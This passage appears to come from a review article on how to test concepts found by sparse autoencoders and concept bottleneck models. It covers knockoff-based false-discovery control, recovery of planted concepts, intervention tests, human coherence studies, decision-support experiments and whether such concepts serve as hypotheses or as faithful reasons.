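Here q is the share of false discoveries the analyst will accept. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large losses estimates how many large wins are due to luck. If 40 features win by at least t and three lose by at least t, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, which just meets a limit of 10%.

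Enkhbayar applied this method to the smallest Pythia model and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed with q set to 10%. According to the formula, at most 11 features can have scored below their copies by at least the margin needed to pass.

The 10% limit is an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 12 of these 129 features are false. It also depends on realistic copies, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which fits poorly because feature strengths are never negative and are often zero. The study used one random seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 would pass with a new set of copies.

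Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail because the sample is too small to detect its effect or because a near-duplicate already supplies the same information.

Passing is also not evidence that the network uses a feature. The label was the sentence's sentiment rather than anything the language model predicted, so a feature could carry information about sentiment that the model ignores. An analyst who wants to explain an income model should use the model's predictions as the label. This would still establish only an association, but it could narrow a long list of features to a number practical to test by intervention.

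### Recovering planted concepts

Nobody has a full list of the right concepts for real data, so researchers also test discovery methods on synthetic data, where they choose the concepts in advance. These tests evaluate the method and not any one concept it finds, but a method that misses the known concepts deserves less trust on real data.

Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 activations and combined about 20 of them at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200.

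In a more realistic version, some directions appeared in about 6% of examples and others in only a few per million. All four types of autoencoder rebuilt about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder trained on payments could therefore rebuild its activations well and still miss a rare kind of fraud.

XNNTab's task may be easier in one respect, because its autoencoder for Adult has twice as many features as activations, compared with 32 times as many in this experiment. Korznikov and colleagues note that a ratio of about two simplifies recovery. But the task may be harder in another respect, because the directions in their experiment occurred independently of one another, unlike youth and part-time work.

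*Measuring What Matters* uses a synthetic task to test what happens when a concept is missing from the list. A model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The benchmark can also produce the robots as text or tables. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, but the training sample contains only six of these shapes. The "discovered" list contains the concepts that annotators would write down after seeing that sample, so it simulates discovery rather than coming from an algorithm.

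An ordinary network classified 88% of the test robots correctly. A bottleneck model with the true concepts reached 92% once the researchers had replaced every concept score with its true value. A bottleneck model with the discovered list reached 86% after the same corrections. It correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new ones, because the list had no concept for a pointed foot in general. This missing concept explains the dependence on examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

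Another design in the benchmark gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves room for extra information. A probe trained on robots with new feet could read their foot shape from these numbers 99% of the time, but probes trained on robots with familiar feet were right only 30% to 90% of the time on the new ones. The model had represented the foot shape, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar robots could not reliably use, so a successful probe does not show that a predictor can use the information.

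### Changing the concept in a realistic input

Testing whether a model uses a concept requires an intervention. Researchers can change the input to check whether the concept's score follows the thing the concept is named after. They can also change the score, keeping the rest of the input fixed, to check whether the prediction depends on that score.

Image studies have found concept scores that fail the first kind of test. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which bottleneck models kept predicting a concept after researchers covered the part of the picture that showed it. But a covered patch is itself unusual, and *CBM-Bench* warns that such changes can create artefacts. It therefore uses SUB, a set of generated bird pictures in which one attribute is swapped for another but the bird still looks complete.

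Six bottleneck models detected the new attribute in 28–34% of these pictures, which is worse than chance, and recognised in 50–61% that the old one was gone. Five of the six had identified concepts in ordinary bird photographs with 95–96% accuracy. The models had probably learned which attributes each species usually has, so a high score for "striped chest" could mean that the bird looked like a species with a striped chest. These models were trained with concept labels, which are not available for discovered concepts.

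For a table, an analyst can edit a real row and check that similar combinations occur in the data. For example, changing a 19-year-old's weekly hours from 20 to 40 gives a believable person, but changing the relationship to "Husband" while leaving the marital status as "Never-married" does not. Columns that depend on each other have to change together. The analyst can instead compare pairs of real people who differ mainly in their hours, although they may also differ in ways the table doesn't record.

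Suppose the edit raises the 19-year-old's high-income score by 3 points. In the earlier example, feature 5 had a weight of −2 and a strength of 1.5 for a person like this. If its strength falls to 0.3 after the edit, its contribution changes from −3.0 to −0.6. Feature 5 accounts for 2.4 of the 3 points, and other features for the rest. If its strength had hardly changed, "part-time" would be a poor description of it, even though the model uses the feature.

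This calculation is exact for XNNTab because its last step is a weighted sum. For a feature in an earlier layer, the analyst would have to set the feature to a strength that occurs in similar rows, run the rest of the network and compare the result with the effect of an equally large change to a random feature. Boosted trees have no feature strengths to set, so the analyst can only edit the row. Such edits can show that the trees respond to a combination of age and hours, but not that they treat it as a single unit.

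### Agreement with human ideas

A concept that passes the first three tests may still mean nothing to people. Predicting activations on held-out rows tests a proposed name but doesn't show whether several people would recognise the same idea without being given the name.

*CBM-Bench* automates part of this for images. It finds the regions that activate a concept, uses a separate vision model to convert them into lists of numbers, and measures how similar the regions are. All five models with discovered concepts had low average coherence, especially on datasets with small object parts, though some individual concepts were highly coherent.

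Two other measures in the benchmark are meant to detect concepts with several meanings, but their results disagree. One uses an image–text model to describe each region and scores how varied the descriptions are. All five models had very mixed concepts by this measure. The other groups the regions by appearance, and its results showed mostly consistent concepts, in line with earlier studies of people. The benchmark's creators prefer this second measure, which they introduced. An analyst's conclusion could depend on which measure they report, so some human checking is still necessary.

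People can also handle only a limited number of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people explanations of different lengths. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when there were 8, but 57% when there were 32, and most wanted no more than 32. Participants given 8-concept explanations predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images, but individual results varied so widely that this is at best a slight advantage. XNNTab averages nearly 29 active features per decision on Adult, which is close to the 32 that most participants set as their limit, and 115 on Covertype, which is far above it.

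### Whether concepts improve decisions

Understanding an explanation is useful mainly if it leads to better decisions. The largest test so far is Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with 705 participants in two studies. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and for those who had a model's help, the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people were right:

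| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Its prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts alongside the model's prediction did not significantly raise their overall accuracy in either study. Concepts did help with the emails the model got wrong, where people who saw them judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction.

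For sparrows, the benefit appeared among people who used the option to change concepts. About a third of the participants with that option never used it. The others were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding the inactive participants made no difference for emails.

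Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to verify and people interact with them. Anyone can check a sparrow for a striped chest, but whether an email applies "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. Changing concepts was associated with higher accuracy for sparrows but not for emails.

Neither study used discovered concepts. The researchers chose six concepts per task from existing annotations and checked by hand that the sparrow concepts were visible in the photographs. A discovered concept may have a doubtful name and no agreed true value, which makes it harder to verify than a concept such as time pressure in an email. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the benefit of discovered concepts than to an estimate of their usual benefit.

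### Hypotheses or reasons

Researchers disagree about what discovered concepts are for, and the purpose determines how many of the tests a concept has to pass. *Position* argues for using them to suggest hypotheses. It starts with evidence that sparse autoencoders do poorly when people already know which concept they want. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder features were no better than those built on the original activations. This is unsurprising because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. In another evaluation, instructing a language model to include a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

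These alternatives need someone to name the concept first. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts, so a researcher can search for those that predict, for example, clicks on news headlines without knowing in advance what to look for. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) similarly recommends using post hoc explanations in business research to propose hypotheses but not to confirm them.

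Other researchers want discovered concepts to faithfully describe how a model reaches its decisions. Leemann and colleagues regard identifiability as a minimum requirement, because if a method cannot recover known components, there is no reason to trust the unknown ones it returns. Karolczak and Stefanowski require the model to use a concept's value ranges as a single unit. To explain a whole decision, the set of concepts must also be reasonably complete.

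The weaker standard is enough for hypotheses about the world. If a feature predicts clicks on new headlines, it doesn't matter whether it came from a trained network, an untrained one or a random direction. The results from Heap and Korznikov and their colleagues therefore do little to undermine this use, but they are a serious problem for anyone who treats a good description score as evidence that a feature is part of a model's reasoning.

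*Position* also proposes using autoencoders to find biases and spurious correlations in models, where the hypothesis is about the model itself. If a lender's autoencoder suggests that the model penalises young part-time workers, an auditor can test this lead on edited applications. But before giving a refused applicant "young part-time worker" as the reason, the lender would have to make a realistic edit to that applicant's record and check that the edit changes the decision through that concept.
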